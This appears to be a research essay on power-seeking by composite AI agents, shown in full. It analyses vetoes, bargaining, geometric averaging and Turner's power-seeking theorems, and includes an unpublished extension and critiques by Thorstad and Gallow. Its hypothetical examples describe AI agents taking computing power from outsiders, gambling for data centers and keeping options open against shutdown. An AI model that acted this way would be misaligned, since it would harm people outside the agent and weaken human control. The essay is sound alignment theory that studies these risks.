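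The drug searcher could instead compensate the composer in advance, but it has only this year's 50 units to offer. If a unit next year is worth 0.9 of a unit now, losing 10 units a year from next year onward is equivalent to losing 90 units today, so the composer refuses. If a unit next year is worth 0.8, the loss is equivalent to 40 units today, and 50 units is enough. More patient members therefore need more compensation. Borrowing from the composer wouldn't help, because the drug searcher might also break its promise to repay. The composer would need no compensation if it could count on getting more than 50 of the 130 units, or about 38 percent.

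Computing power, money and access to weapons can give the member who controls them more power in the next round of bargaining. Powell discusses territory that has the same effect, such as the Golan Heights, which gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, bargaining over such territory doesn't lead to war as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. One side concedes a little at a time, and at each step fighting would be no better for it than conceding again. War breaks out only when a concession would cause a sudden jump in power. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, war is certain only if the jump is fairly large.

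Members of a composite agent might end up worse off in the same gradual way if all they can do is disrupt the agent. A member that keeps a veto over every acquisition is better off, because it can refuse the first step if it expects later ones to hurt it. Foresight is important because each step might look harmless by itself.

Governments can pass up growth for this reason. Powell draws on work by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, who described how elected leaders may turn down investments that would benefit the whole country but lower their own chances of staying in power. The other party can't credibly promise to compensate them after taking office. Leaders may also hold back when somebody else might decide who gets the returns. But a lack of trust can also make a divided agent more aggressive. In another of Powell's models, a faction starts a war that a unified state would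 avoid, because victory would help the faction stay in power.

Two other obstacles to agreement are private information and indivisible resources. A member who doesn't know the least the other would accept may offer too little, and the other may veto a deal that a better offer would have secured. If the members can't divide a resource, such as a single building site, they can toss a coin for it. Both may prefer an even chance of getting it to getting nothing, but the loser has to accept the result. Powell concludes that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too.

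Firms can partly solve their commitment problems with contracts and courts. Software might do so in other ways, such as by letting members read each other's code to check that a promise was built in. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, considers the possibility that some AIs could make credible commitments. It wants to develop changes to bargaining strategies that leave all parties better off whatever strategies they started with, and it warns that AIs or the people working with them might lock in commitments that rule out such changes. If AI systems turn out to be good at keeping bargains, their members will have one less reason to veto growth.

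The amount of resources at stake also matters. Tarsney argued that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. For a composite agent, the prospect of such a large gain makes agreement easier in one respect, because even a small share can leave a member better off. If the total rose from 100 units to 10,000, a member with 50 units would gain from any share above half a percent. But a member who came to control nearly all the resources might no longer need anybody's consent, and the others would have to decide beforehand whether to take that risk.

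### Uses and means

Every member also has to get something it wants out of the acquisition, but the new resource doesn't have to be useful to all of them directly. The members who benefit from it can give the others something else they value. For example, the composer has no use for laboratory equipment, but it might agree to acquire some in exchange for a few of the drug searcher's units of computing power.

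Some members would not benefit from a share of the new resources. For example, a member that wants only to keep a single clock running may already have enough electricity. Such a member would block all growth under a strict rule, which requires every member to prefer the change, but not under a weaker rule, which requires only that nobody is worse off. A designer who hoped to limit an agent by including an easily satisfied member would therefore have to choose the strict rule, and the agent would then also need this member's active support for everything else it did. A member that wanted the agent to stay small for its own sake would block growth under either rule.

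Members may also object to how the agent gets its resources. If one member refuses to steal under any circumstances, offering it a share of stolen computing power won't change its mind. But that member objects to theft, not growth, so the members can look for another way to get the computing power, such as buying it or persuading somebody to give it to them. Such a veto is likely to stop growth only if it covers every method the agent can think of, and a more capable agent can think of more methods.

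### People without a veto

The drug searcher and the composer can acquire their 30 units by building new machines or by taking over someone else's. If neither cares about outsiders and the costs are the same, they will find the two plans equally good, because a unanimity rule counts only the members' preferences and gives no veto to the people who lose their machines. Treutlein describes a similar effect, in which two agents who cooperate sometimes leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

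Outsiders have some protection if a member cares about them, but the other members may be able to win that member's agreement by offering it a larger share. Suppose the composer counts each unit that outsiders lose as 0.3 of a unit lost to itself. Taking 30 units from them then counts as a loss of 9 for the composer, and half of the proceeds, 15 units, more than makes up for it. If it counts each unit as 0.6, the loss is 18, but the drug searcher can give it 20 of the 30 units and still gain 10. The composer is sure to veto the theft only if it cares about the outsiders' resources at least as much as its own, or if it rejects theft outright.

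Outsiders can also make the seizure unprofitable. If trying to take the 30 units carried a 50% chance of an 80-unit fine, the expected fine of 40 units would exceed the gain. Members who cared only about their average result would have no way to divide the proceeds that all of them would accept, and they would leave the outsiders alone for the same reason a single maximizer would.

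## Does geometric averaging reduce the appetite for resources?

A geometric maximizer doesn't need its members' consent, so it may accept growth that one of them would veto. It might still want fewer resources than an agent that maximizes a weighted sum. Scott Garrabrant, whose work Ngo drew on, is the main advocate of combining goals geometrically, which he calls geometric rationality.

Garrabrant's agent averages twice. It first takes each member's ordinary expected utility over the possible outcomes, and then takes a geometric average over the members. If the members have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1, the value of a lottery L is

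V(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × …

### Why give up independence?

Such an agent can violate the independence axiom, as the bakery did when it preferred tossing a coin for the holiday. In November 2022 Garrabrant defended such violations with the example of a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, which he would love and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide to go if he gets the offer. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta rather than Boston, because Bob has already had a good chance of getting what he wants.

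The numbers below are invented to fit the story. California is worth 10 to Bob and 2 to Alice. Alice and Bob have equal weights, so the product ranks the plans in the same order as the geometric average.

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 | **8** |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.4 | **19.7** |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 2 | 17.6 |

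Independence forbids this reversal, because the last two plans differ only in what happens if there is no offer. The usual defense of the axiom is that a trader could exploit the couple by charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston once the offer has fallen through. Garrabrant replied that the couple would refuse, because they chose a plan that was fair across both possibilities and still want to carry it out after learning which one came true.

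*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) generalizes this reply. An agent can drop independence without being vulnerable to such trades if it picks the best overall plan at the start and never reconsiders, a policy called resolute choice. In a comment, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that a resolute agent must sometimes act against its preferences at the moment of choice. If it changes its preferences to match the plan, it no longer defends its original ones.

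An agent that does reconsider can pass up growth that would have benefited everyone in expectation. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proved this for rules that give extra weight to people with low expectations, and the geometric average is equivalent to one of these rules. Suppose two members have 10 units each, and a new venture would leave one with 16 and the other with 5, depending on a coin toss. After the toss, the agent refuses the venture because 16 × 5 is less than 10 × 10. But if it had planned to accept either way, each member would have expected 10.5 units before the toss.

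A resolute agent would adopt that plan and keep to it. Resolute choice, the remedy for exploitation, therefore makes the agent more willing to grow, at least in this example. Gustafsson objects that the starting point for resolute choice seems arbitrary, since no past moment is obviously the right one from which to judge every later decision.

### Must a group maximize a sum?

The main objection to geometric rationality is that Harsanyi had already shown that a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. On this view, Nash bargaining may be a sensible way to settle disputes, but only a weighted sum counts as a preference. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a more direct argument from Harsanyi, that someone with an equal chance of being put in anybody's place would maximize their own expected utility by choosing the society with the highest arithmetic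 mean of utility.

Garrabrant answered that he was describing the preferences of the couple, and asked why Bob could have preferences if the couple couldn't. He conceded that if Bob could compensate Alice at a fixed exchange rate, they should maximize the sum and Bob should compensate her afterwards. His example assumes that no efficient compensation is possible for a decision as big as where to spend the rest of their lives.

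Supporters of geometric averaging add that a sum is a poor model of an agreement. If two people each value money in proportion to the amount, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum will either give all of a $100 prize to one of them or be indifferent to how they divide it. It's hard to see why both would agree to be represented by such an agent. A geometric maximizer divides the money in proportion to their weights. This seems a good reply, because Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence, so it can't be used to show that the group should.

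Another suggestion is to save independence by describing the outcomes in more detail, but fixed utilities for the detailed outcomes can't reproduce the couple's choices. "Atlanta after missing out on California" could count as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", with its own utility, but that utility would be the same however likely the California offer had been. The couple's choice depends on that likelihood. With the numbers above and an 8 percent chance instead of 80, they would fall back on Boston.

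This dispute matters less for power-seeking than one might expect. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) showed that when an agent can randomize and can give every member positive utility, the members' utilities can always be rescaled so that the option with the highest geometric average also has the highest weighted sum. For any single choice a geometric maximizer makes, some ordinary maximizer could therefore have made the same one. The two kinds of agent differ only in how their choices change from one situation to the next.

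### Safe gains

A plan that raises every member's expected utility also raises the geometric average. A geometric maximizer will therefore prefer a safe gain for everyone to the status quo, as a weighted-sum maximizer would.

It can also want the gain just as strongly. Suppose each member values resources in proportion to the amount it gets, and the agent can divide R units as it likes. The geometric average is highest when each member's share equals its weight, which gives

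V = (w₁R)^w₁ × (w₂R)^w₂ × … = R × (w₁^w₁ × w₂^w₂ × …).

The part in brackets doesn't depend on R, so doubling the agent's resources doubles their value to it. When the drug searcher and the composer go from 100 units to 130, the geometric average with equal weights rises 30 percent, from 50 to 65. A weighted sum would also rise by 30 percent, although it would divide the new units differently.

Geometric averaging restrains an agent when a gain is lopsided and the members can't share it, as when it kept Ada and Ben from buying the rival bakery. If Ada could have paid Ben out of the profits, the purchase might have been the better choice under both rules.

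### Averaging over outcomes or over members

Geometric agents can behave very differently depending on what they average over. People sometimes expect them to be cautious because they associate geometric averages with Kelly betting, a method for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a bet. Garrabrant's *The Geometric Expectation* (2022) treats Kelly betting and Nash bargaining as two uses of the same average. A Kelly bettor averages wealth geometrically over the possible outcomes of the bet, while a Nash bargaining agent averages over its members, as if it didn't know which of them it was.

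Consider a gamble that doubles an agent's resources with probability 0.6 and otherwise cuts them to a tenth. It might be an attempt to seize a rival's data centers. If the agent averages geometrically over outcomes, the gamble is worth

2^0.6 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.60

of what it has now, so it refuses. Now suppose the agent averages geometrically only over two members, who have equal shares and value resources in proportion to the amount. Each member has 0.50 of the present total. With the gamble, each expects

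0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62.

The geometric average of 0.62 and 0.62 is 0.62, so this agent accepts.

The agent would even accept a 51 percent chance of doubling everything against a 49 percent chance of losing it all, since each member's expectation rises from 0.50 to 0.51. If it took that bet twenty times, each member's expectation would rise by about 49 percent, but the agent's chance of having anything left would be about 1 in 700,000.

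Members may themselves be risk-averse. If each member's utility were the square root of its resources, each extra unit would matter less than the last. The 60 percent gamble would then lower each member's expected utility to about 97.5 percent of its present level, and the agent would refuse. But a single agent with the same utility function would also refuse, so the geometric average over members adds no caution in this case.

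Averaging geometrically over outcomes doesn't remove an agent's appetite for resources either. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* (2022), Garrabrant mentions the usual reason for betting this way: in the long run, the people who do it are almost sure to hold all the money. If it could choose its stake in the 60 percent gamble, a Kelly bettor would bet about 27 percent of its resources. Its holdings would typically grow by about 3 percent a round, or roughly 25-fold over a hundred rounds. Such an agent is less likely to risk everything on one attempt to seize power, but it may be better at accumulating power slowly.

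### An ambitious member and a modest one

In another example from November 2022, Garrabrant imagined a person torn between saving the world and playing video games. The ambitious part has a weight of 2/3 and the gaming part 1/3. The person may be in any of five equally likely worlds, and an hour of effort does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. They have to decide in advance what fraction of their time, p₁ to p₅, to spend on saving each world. They maximize

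(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3).

The best plan is to spend all their time on games in worlds 1 and 2, and all of it on saving the world in worlds 3, 4 and 5. The table compares this plan with plans that use other cutoffs. The last column shows the cube of the formula's value, which gives the same ranking.

| Worlds in which the person tries to save the world | Good done (A) | Worlds left for games (B) | A² × B |
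|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 2 | **288** |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 14 | 1 | 196 |
| All five | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The ambitious part gets 60 percent of the time but does 80 percent of the good it could have done with the full amount. It gives up the worlds where the person has little influence and takes full control of those where they have the most. If a powerful AI were divided this way, its modest part might be satisfied mainly in situations where the AI couldn't have done much anyway.

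Garrabrant thought this plan exploits the gaming part, which wants to play in whichever world is real and gains nothing from games in the others. He therefore replaced that part with five gaming members, one per world, each with a weight of 1/15. The best fraction of time to spend saving world i is then (i − 1)/i, or 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 for the five worlds.

To see why, we can multiply the gaming member's factor in world i, 1 − pᵢ, by 10i, since constant multipliers don't change which plan is best. The person is then maximizing the geometric average of fifteen numbers, with the ambitious part's factor counted ten times and each gaming member's once. The fifteen numbers always add up to 150, so their ordinary average is 10, and their geometric average can't exceed that. It reaches 10 only when all fifteen numbers equal 10, as they do with these fractions.

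Some games now survive even in world 5, although the ambitious part still gets 80 percent of the time there. A designer who wanted a modest member to restrain an AI where the AI is strongest would have to make that member care about each situation separately.

### Fanatical members

Garrabrant multiplied the ambitious part's utility by 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, and neither plan changed. Multiplying the utility of a member with weight w by K multiplies every option's geometric average by K^w, so the ranking stays the same. In a weighted sum, a large enough K would give the ambitious part all the time in all five worlds. Garrabrant illustrates the problem with a Cookie Monster who gets so much utility from each cookie that a utilitarian would devote nearly everything to feeding him.

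A geometric maximizer prevents a fanatical member from taking over merely by caring more, or claiming to. But it doesn't reduce the agent's overall appetite for resources, because each member gets a share set by its weight and gains whenever the total grows. Three fanatics with equal weights would divide a galaxy into thirds, and each would want a second galaxy.

Geometric averaging also protects only against changes in the units of utility. A fanatic can still have a large influence if it thinks one outcome is vastly better than another. Suppose two members with equal weights both have a utility of 1 at present. A reckless plan would give the fanatic a one-in-a-million chance of a utility of a billion and otherwise zero, and would leave the other member with 0.01. The agent still takes an ordinary average over outcomes for each member, so the fanatic's expected utility is 1,000. The product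 of the two members' utilities therefore rises from 1 to 10, and the agent goes ahead with the plan.

To block the plan, a designer would have to limit the ratio of a member's utility for any outcome to its utility for the present, and that ratio depends on where the member's zero lies. Capping utilities at 1 wouldn't be enough, because the fanatic could still rate the present at one billionth and the jackpot at 1.

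### Where to put zero

Garrabrant suggests thinking of the zero point as a default world that the agent could achieve and from which it could make everyone better off, but he leaves open how to find it. In the table below, two members with equal weights have 50 units each and consider three ways to acquire more. The entries are the products of the two members' utilities, measured from different zero points.

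| Result for the two members | Zero at present holdings | Zero at no resources | Zero at 100 units below nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as they are (50, 50) | 0 | 2,500 | 22,500 |
| Shared gain (65, 65) | **225** | **4,225** | **27,225** |
| Large uneven gain (120, 40) | ruled out | **4,800** | **30,800** |
| Small uneven gain (90, 25) | ruled out | 2,250 | **23,750** |

Bold entries are plans the agent prefers to staying as it is. It prefers the shared gain wherever the zero is set. With zero at present holdings, any member that would lose something can veto a plan, as in Nash bargaining. As the zero moves down, the agent accepts gains that are less evenly shared and behaves more like one that maximizes a sum. The zero point can therefore affect what the agent takes more than the choice of a geometric average does, although no setting makes the agent turn down resources that benefit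 every member. The product includes no factor for people outside the agent.

Members who can't gain by exaggerating their stakes could still gain by exaggerating their needs. If two members divide 100 units to maximize the product of their utilities, and each assigns zero utility to receiving nothing, each gets 50. If one convinces the other that anything below 40 units is worthless to it, it gets 70.

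Designers also have to rule out options below the zero explicitly. If a plan leaves each of two members 20 units below the zero, the product of their gains is −20 × −20, or 400. An agent that maximized the product without this rule would choose that plan over the shared gain, which scores 225. A commenter on *Geometric UDT*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Abram Demski, pointed out this flaw in the essay's formula.

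Demski's proposal is for an AI that doesn't know what humans value. Each hypothesis about human values is treated as a member, and its zero point is the expected value, under that hypothesis, of having the AI simply act on whatever it learns. This guarantees that no hypothesis does worse than it would under an ordinary learning agent. But that agent may already be using everything it controls, which would put the zero point far from a world in which the AI does nothing.

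Demski also noticed a problem when two members are exactly opposed. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the only plans that make neither worse off leave both with zero gain, and the whole product is then zero however much the other members gain. A unanimity rule would keep the agent at its default in this case. A geometric maximizer is indifferent between the default and these plans, so whether it acquires anything depends on how it breaks ties. Demski tentatively suggests looking for plans that are good for a winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the correct one. If the coalition left out one of the two opponents, that member could no longer hold back growth that the rest wanted.

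## Do the power-seeking theorems cover vetoes and bargaining?

The bakery's plans and the deals between the drug searcher and the composer are single cases, and different numbers would have led to different choices. For more general results, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and several colleagues hold a situation fixed, vary the agent's goal, and count how many goals would lead the agent to stay alive and keep its options open. Their theorems are about agents with one utility function, but the proofs extend to many composite agents. The main exception is an agent whose members can veto any departure from a fixed default.

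### The original theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move from state to state and collect a reward in each one. A reward function lists the reward for every state. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. The average is taken over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

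Suppose an agent can shut down, enter a room on its left or enter a room on its right, and can't come back from any of them. With the states relabeled, every path through the left room matches one through the right room, but the right room has extra paths. Staying shut down matches a path in either room. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, the right room gives the agent at least as much power as the left, and the left at least as much as shutdown. Optimal agents also tend to choose the right room over the left, and the left over shutdown. "Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the place with more options as favor the place with fewer.

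### Pac-Man's six goals

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent act optimally. In their main example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple.

Suppose Pac-Man's utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six orders. In two of them, being killed by the ghost is worth 10, so Pac-Man goes left and dies. In the other four, he goes right. The six orders form an orbit, which is the set of goals that assign the same utilities to the outcomes in different orders.

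A decision rule is retargetable from death to fruit if a single permutation of the outcomes turns every goal for which the rule favors death into one for which it favors fruit. Exchanging the utilities of the ghost and the cherry does this for a maximizer, because whenever the ghost had the utility of 10, the cherry has it after the exchange. The input doesn't have to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli describe a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes left only if the number is 1. This rule is retargetable because exchanging 1 with any other number saves Pac-Man. A "stubborn" rule that goes left for every input isn't retargetable.

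Their Proposition 3.4 covers any rule that one permutation can retarget from a set of outcomes A to a set B. In every orbit, at least as many goals lead such a rule to favor B as lead it to favor A. This is because the permutation pairs each goal that leads to A with a goal that leads to B, and no two goals that lead to A are paired with the same goal.

Theorem 3.6 strengthens this when n permutations are available. Within the orbit, each must turn every goal that leads to A into a goal that leads to B. The new goals must be ones the agent could have, and no two permutations may produce the same new goal. The goals that lead to B then outnumber those that lead to A by at least n to one. Pac-Man has two such permutations, since the ghost can trade places with the cherry or with the apple, which gives the ratio of four to two.

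For a utility maximizer, the theorem applies if B contains n copies of A, meaning that relabeling the outcomes can turn A into n separate parts of B. Having more outcomes on one side isn't enough. Suppose going right gave Pac-Man a 70 percent chance of one fruit and a 30 percent chance of the other, and he could choose which fruit had the better odds. He would still have two options on the right and one on the left. But with utilities of 10, 8 and 0, he would go left in four of the six possible assignments: the two where the ghost is worth 10, and the two where it is worth 8 and the best gamble on the right is worth 7.

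The theorem also applies to agents that maximize poorly or not at all. A Pac-Man who tries to get as little utility as possible also survives in four cases out of six. One who picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3 is more likely to end up with fruit than with the ghost in two cases, and equally likely in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli proved the result for any rule whose choices depend only on the number of options and their expected utilities.

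They speculated that better learning algorithms are more retargetable, and illustrated the idea with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple. An early algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to its rewards could lead it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than a sword in another room, and will leave if someone swaps the two rewards. People want agents they can direct to many tasks, so they have reason to build retargetable ones.

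The goals have to be about outcomes, though. In the game's opening position, the player has five moves, one of which is climbing down. If an agent cares only about which move it makes, at least four times as many possible goals favor the other moves as favor climbing down. If climbing down were the only safe move, most of these goals would get the agent killed.

### Several utility functions at once

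Turner and Tadepalli didn't discuss agents with several members. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the theorem to trained agents, but it also has a single set of rewards. There seems to be no published extension to several utility functions. The extension below is unpublished and is derived from Turner and Tadepalli's lemmas.

Suppose Pac-Man has two members, so each outcome has a pair of utilities, one for each member. A permutation moves whole pairs from one outcome to another, so it changes what the members disagree about but not how much they disagree. Let the pairs be (9, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 9). The table shows the six ways to assign them and what Pac-Man would choose under two decision rules. In the Nash column, both members get 0 if they fail to agree. In the last column, Pac-Man walks into the ghost unless both members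 prefer something else.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Nash bargaining | Unanimity, with the ghost as default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | (5, 5) | (1, 9) | **cherry** | ghost |
| (9, 1) | (1, 9) | (5, 5) | **apple** | ghost |
| (5, 5) | (9, 1) | (1, 9) | ghost | ghost |
| (5, 5) | (1, 9) | (9, 1) | ghost | ghost |
| (1, 9) | (9, 1) | (5, 5) | **apple** | ghost |
| (1, 9) | (5, 5) | (9, 1) | **cherry** | ghost |

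Nash bargaining always picks the outcome with (5, 5), since 5 × 5 is more than 9 × 1. The ghost has that pair in only two of the six rows, so Pac-Man survives in the other four, as he did with one utility function.

The same reasoning works for any rule that treats outcomes alike apart from their utilities. If we relabel the outcomes and move the utilities with the labels, such a rule's choice moves too. Turner and Tadepalli's lemmas allow any input on which permutations of the outcomes can act, including a list of utility functions. If B contains n copies of A, and the relabelings leave the whole menu of options unchanged, then in every orbit the lists that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least n to one.

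Weighted sums and weighted geometric averages pass this test. The members don't need equal weights, because the permutations swap outcomes, not members. Nash bargaining passes if the disagreement point is a fixed set of numbers, for example when each member receives a set payment if talks fail. A committee that has no default and picks at random among the undominated options also passes.

That committee has incomplete preferences, and the geometric and Nash rules can violate independence when they choose among lotteries. Neither violation excludes an agent from the theorem. An agent can therefore violate completeness and independence, two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and still tend to keep its options open, in the sense that most of the goals in each orbit favor doing so.

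### A default that stays in place

The unanimity rule in the last column of the table behaves like the stubborn rule. The two members rank the outcomes in exactly opposite orders, so no outcome is better than another for both of them. Moving the pairs around doesn't change this, so Pac-Man walks into the ghost in all six cases and no permutation can retarget him. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that their results apply only to retargetable rules.

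The proof fails here because the ghost has a role that doesn't depend on its utilities. In Turner and Tadepalli's lemmas, a rule can depend on something besides utilities only if the permutations leave that thing unchanged. Swapping the ghost with the cherry would make the cherry the default, but the ghost is actually still the default. Nash bargaining has the same problem if Pac-Man meets the ghost whenever the talks fail. The disagreement point is then the ghost's pair of utilities, and no fruit in any of the six rows gives both members more.

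The members don't have to be exact opposites for this to happen. Two members can rank three outcomes in 36 ways, which form six orbits of six. In only two of these orbits, Pac-Man gets fruit in four of the six cases. In three others he meets the ghost in four of the six, and in the last he meets it in all six. Contracts weaken vetoes, so the members could escape some of these deadlocks by agreeing, for example, to toss a coin between their favorite outcomes.

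Vetoes with a fixed default make the agent act less often, but they don't by themselves make it prefer modest actions when it does act. Suppose an agent's default is to carry on as it is, and it can instead adopt one modest plan or either of two ambitious plans that require a lot of power. A permutation that exchanges the modest plan with one of the ambitious plans doesn't move the default, so the extended theorem applies to the choice among the three plans. In every orbit, at least twice as many lists lead to an ambitious plan as to the modest one. For vetoes to make the agent prefer modest actions, ambitious plans would have to hurt more members than modest ones do, which depends on the members' goals.

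### How often does the default survive?

Most members' preferences are neither exactly opposite nor identical. Suppose that each member ranks N outcomes, including the default, at random and independently of the others, and that the agent leaves the default whenever there is another outcome that every member prefers to it.

With one member, the default survives only if it is that member's favorite, which has a probability of 1/N.

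With two members, the default is equally likely to be in any position on the first member's list. If it is in position r, then r − 1 outcomes are above it, and it survives if the second member prefers it to all of them. The probability of that is 1/r. Averaging over the possible positions gives

P₂ = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/N = H_N/N,

where H_N stands for the sum in brackets.

With three members, the other two have to decide between the default and the r − 1 outcomes that the first member likes better. That is the two-member problem with r outcomes, so

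P₃ = (H₁/1 + H₂/2 + … + H_N/N)/N = (H_N² + S_N)/(2N),

where S_N = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/N². Repeating the step gives the result for any number of members.

| Outcomes, including the default | One member | Two members | Three members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

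Vetoes therefore restrain an agent well if it has few options and its members' goals are unrelated, but much less as the options multiply. Among five members with unrelated goals, at least one would veto almost any single proposal. But if the five rank 100 outcomes at random, the agent leaves the default 56 percent of the time, because with so many proposals there is a good chance that one will suit everybody.

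Vetoes still make leaving the default less likely in large menus. With 100 outcomes, a single agent leaves the default 99 times for each time it stays, compared with about 18 times for two members with vetoes and about 6 for three. But an agent can usually think of more options as it becomes more capable, so a number of members that was enough to restrain it at first may not be enough later.

Assuming that the members' goals are unrelated is also generous when resources are at stake, because the agent will act if there is even one gain its members can share, such as the 30 extra units for the drug searcher and the composer.

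### Do the counts predict anything?

Turner has since become more doubtful about the 2021 paper, and has called its focus on optimal policies a red herring for alignment. Turner also thinks the paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to get. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards change an agent during training, and that the resulting agent may not aim at reward at all. Turner considers the 2022 paper more likely to apply to real agents, because its argument depends only on whether changing the input to training would change what the trained agent does.

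How much this doubt affects a composite agent depends on where its members come from. If engineers write each member's utility function into a program, they can permute the outcomes in every function, and the extended theorem applies directly. If the members emerge during training, nobody can edit their goals that way. Changing the rewards might alter one member's goals but not the others', which would also change how much the members disagree.

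Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more basic objection. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions greatly increases the number of permutations that favor crime, but doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. Permutations are informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values, and Thorstad doubts that this is true of an intelligent agent that can learn values from reasonably good training.

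This objection applies fully to the survival figures in the table above. Those figures are shares of conceivable committees, and they would be probabilities for real committees only if real members' rankings were random. The objection has less force against the result for members with opposite rankings, because that result holds under every permutation and so doesn't require guessing which permutations are likely. The result still depends on the members actually having opposite rankings.

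In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticized the theorems for assuming almost nothing about an agent's designers. The designer of a composite agent chooses the default, the decision rule, and perhaps the members. For example, a designer might always include one member that prefers the default to everything else. Permuting the outcomes would turn that member into one that prefers something else, which the designer would never have built. Theorem 3.6 requires the permuted goals to be ones the agent could have, so it wouldn't apply to this agent.

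Thorstad also questions whether counting outcomes makes sense. Suppose that instead of shutting down, the agent can enter Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where it does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything in the other rooms, and by the 2021 theorem most reward functions favor going there. If agents would go, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states doesn't matter, and we can't expect agents to avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

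This is a serious problem for the survival figures too, because they depend on how finely the world is divided into outcomes. With two members and 100 outcomes, the default survives about 5 percent of the time. If the members regard the 99 alternatives as near-copies of one another, there are effectively only two outcomes, and the default survives 75 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the members rank all 99 alternatives separately, but 90 are different ways of counting sheep and only nine require power. The members then leave the default 95 percent of the time, but choose one of the nine only about 9 percent of the time.

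Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds that even if agents did seek some power, they might seek far less than arguments about catastrophe require. The extended theorem has the same gap, but the argument that members can divide a gain does not, because it is directly about resources and doesn't count goals.

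### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses probabilities where Turner and his colleagues use permutations. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. Nobody has reason to expect Sia to like one possible future more than another, and learning how much she likes one reveals nothing about how much she likes the others. Given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, but with three or more, some can be more likely than others to be her favorite.

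Gallow finds that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that lead to more choices later. In many decisions, she also tends to preserve her current desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or cognitive enhancement, and concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false.

Pac-Man's tendency to go right shows the bias towards later choices, so Gallow's result agrees with Turner's in that case. But Gallow argues that this bias is different from a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she survives. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so random desires usually favor it. He adds that an act can be more likely than its rivals and still be unlikely. A person asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to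 say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Gallow doesn't discuss vetoes, but his bias towards predictable acts has a large effect on them. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, her expected utility for every act has the same average, but its spread is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the act's possible results. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for one with four equally likely results. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst.

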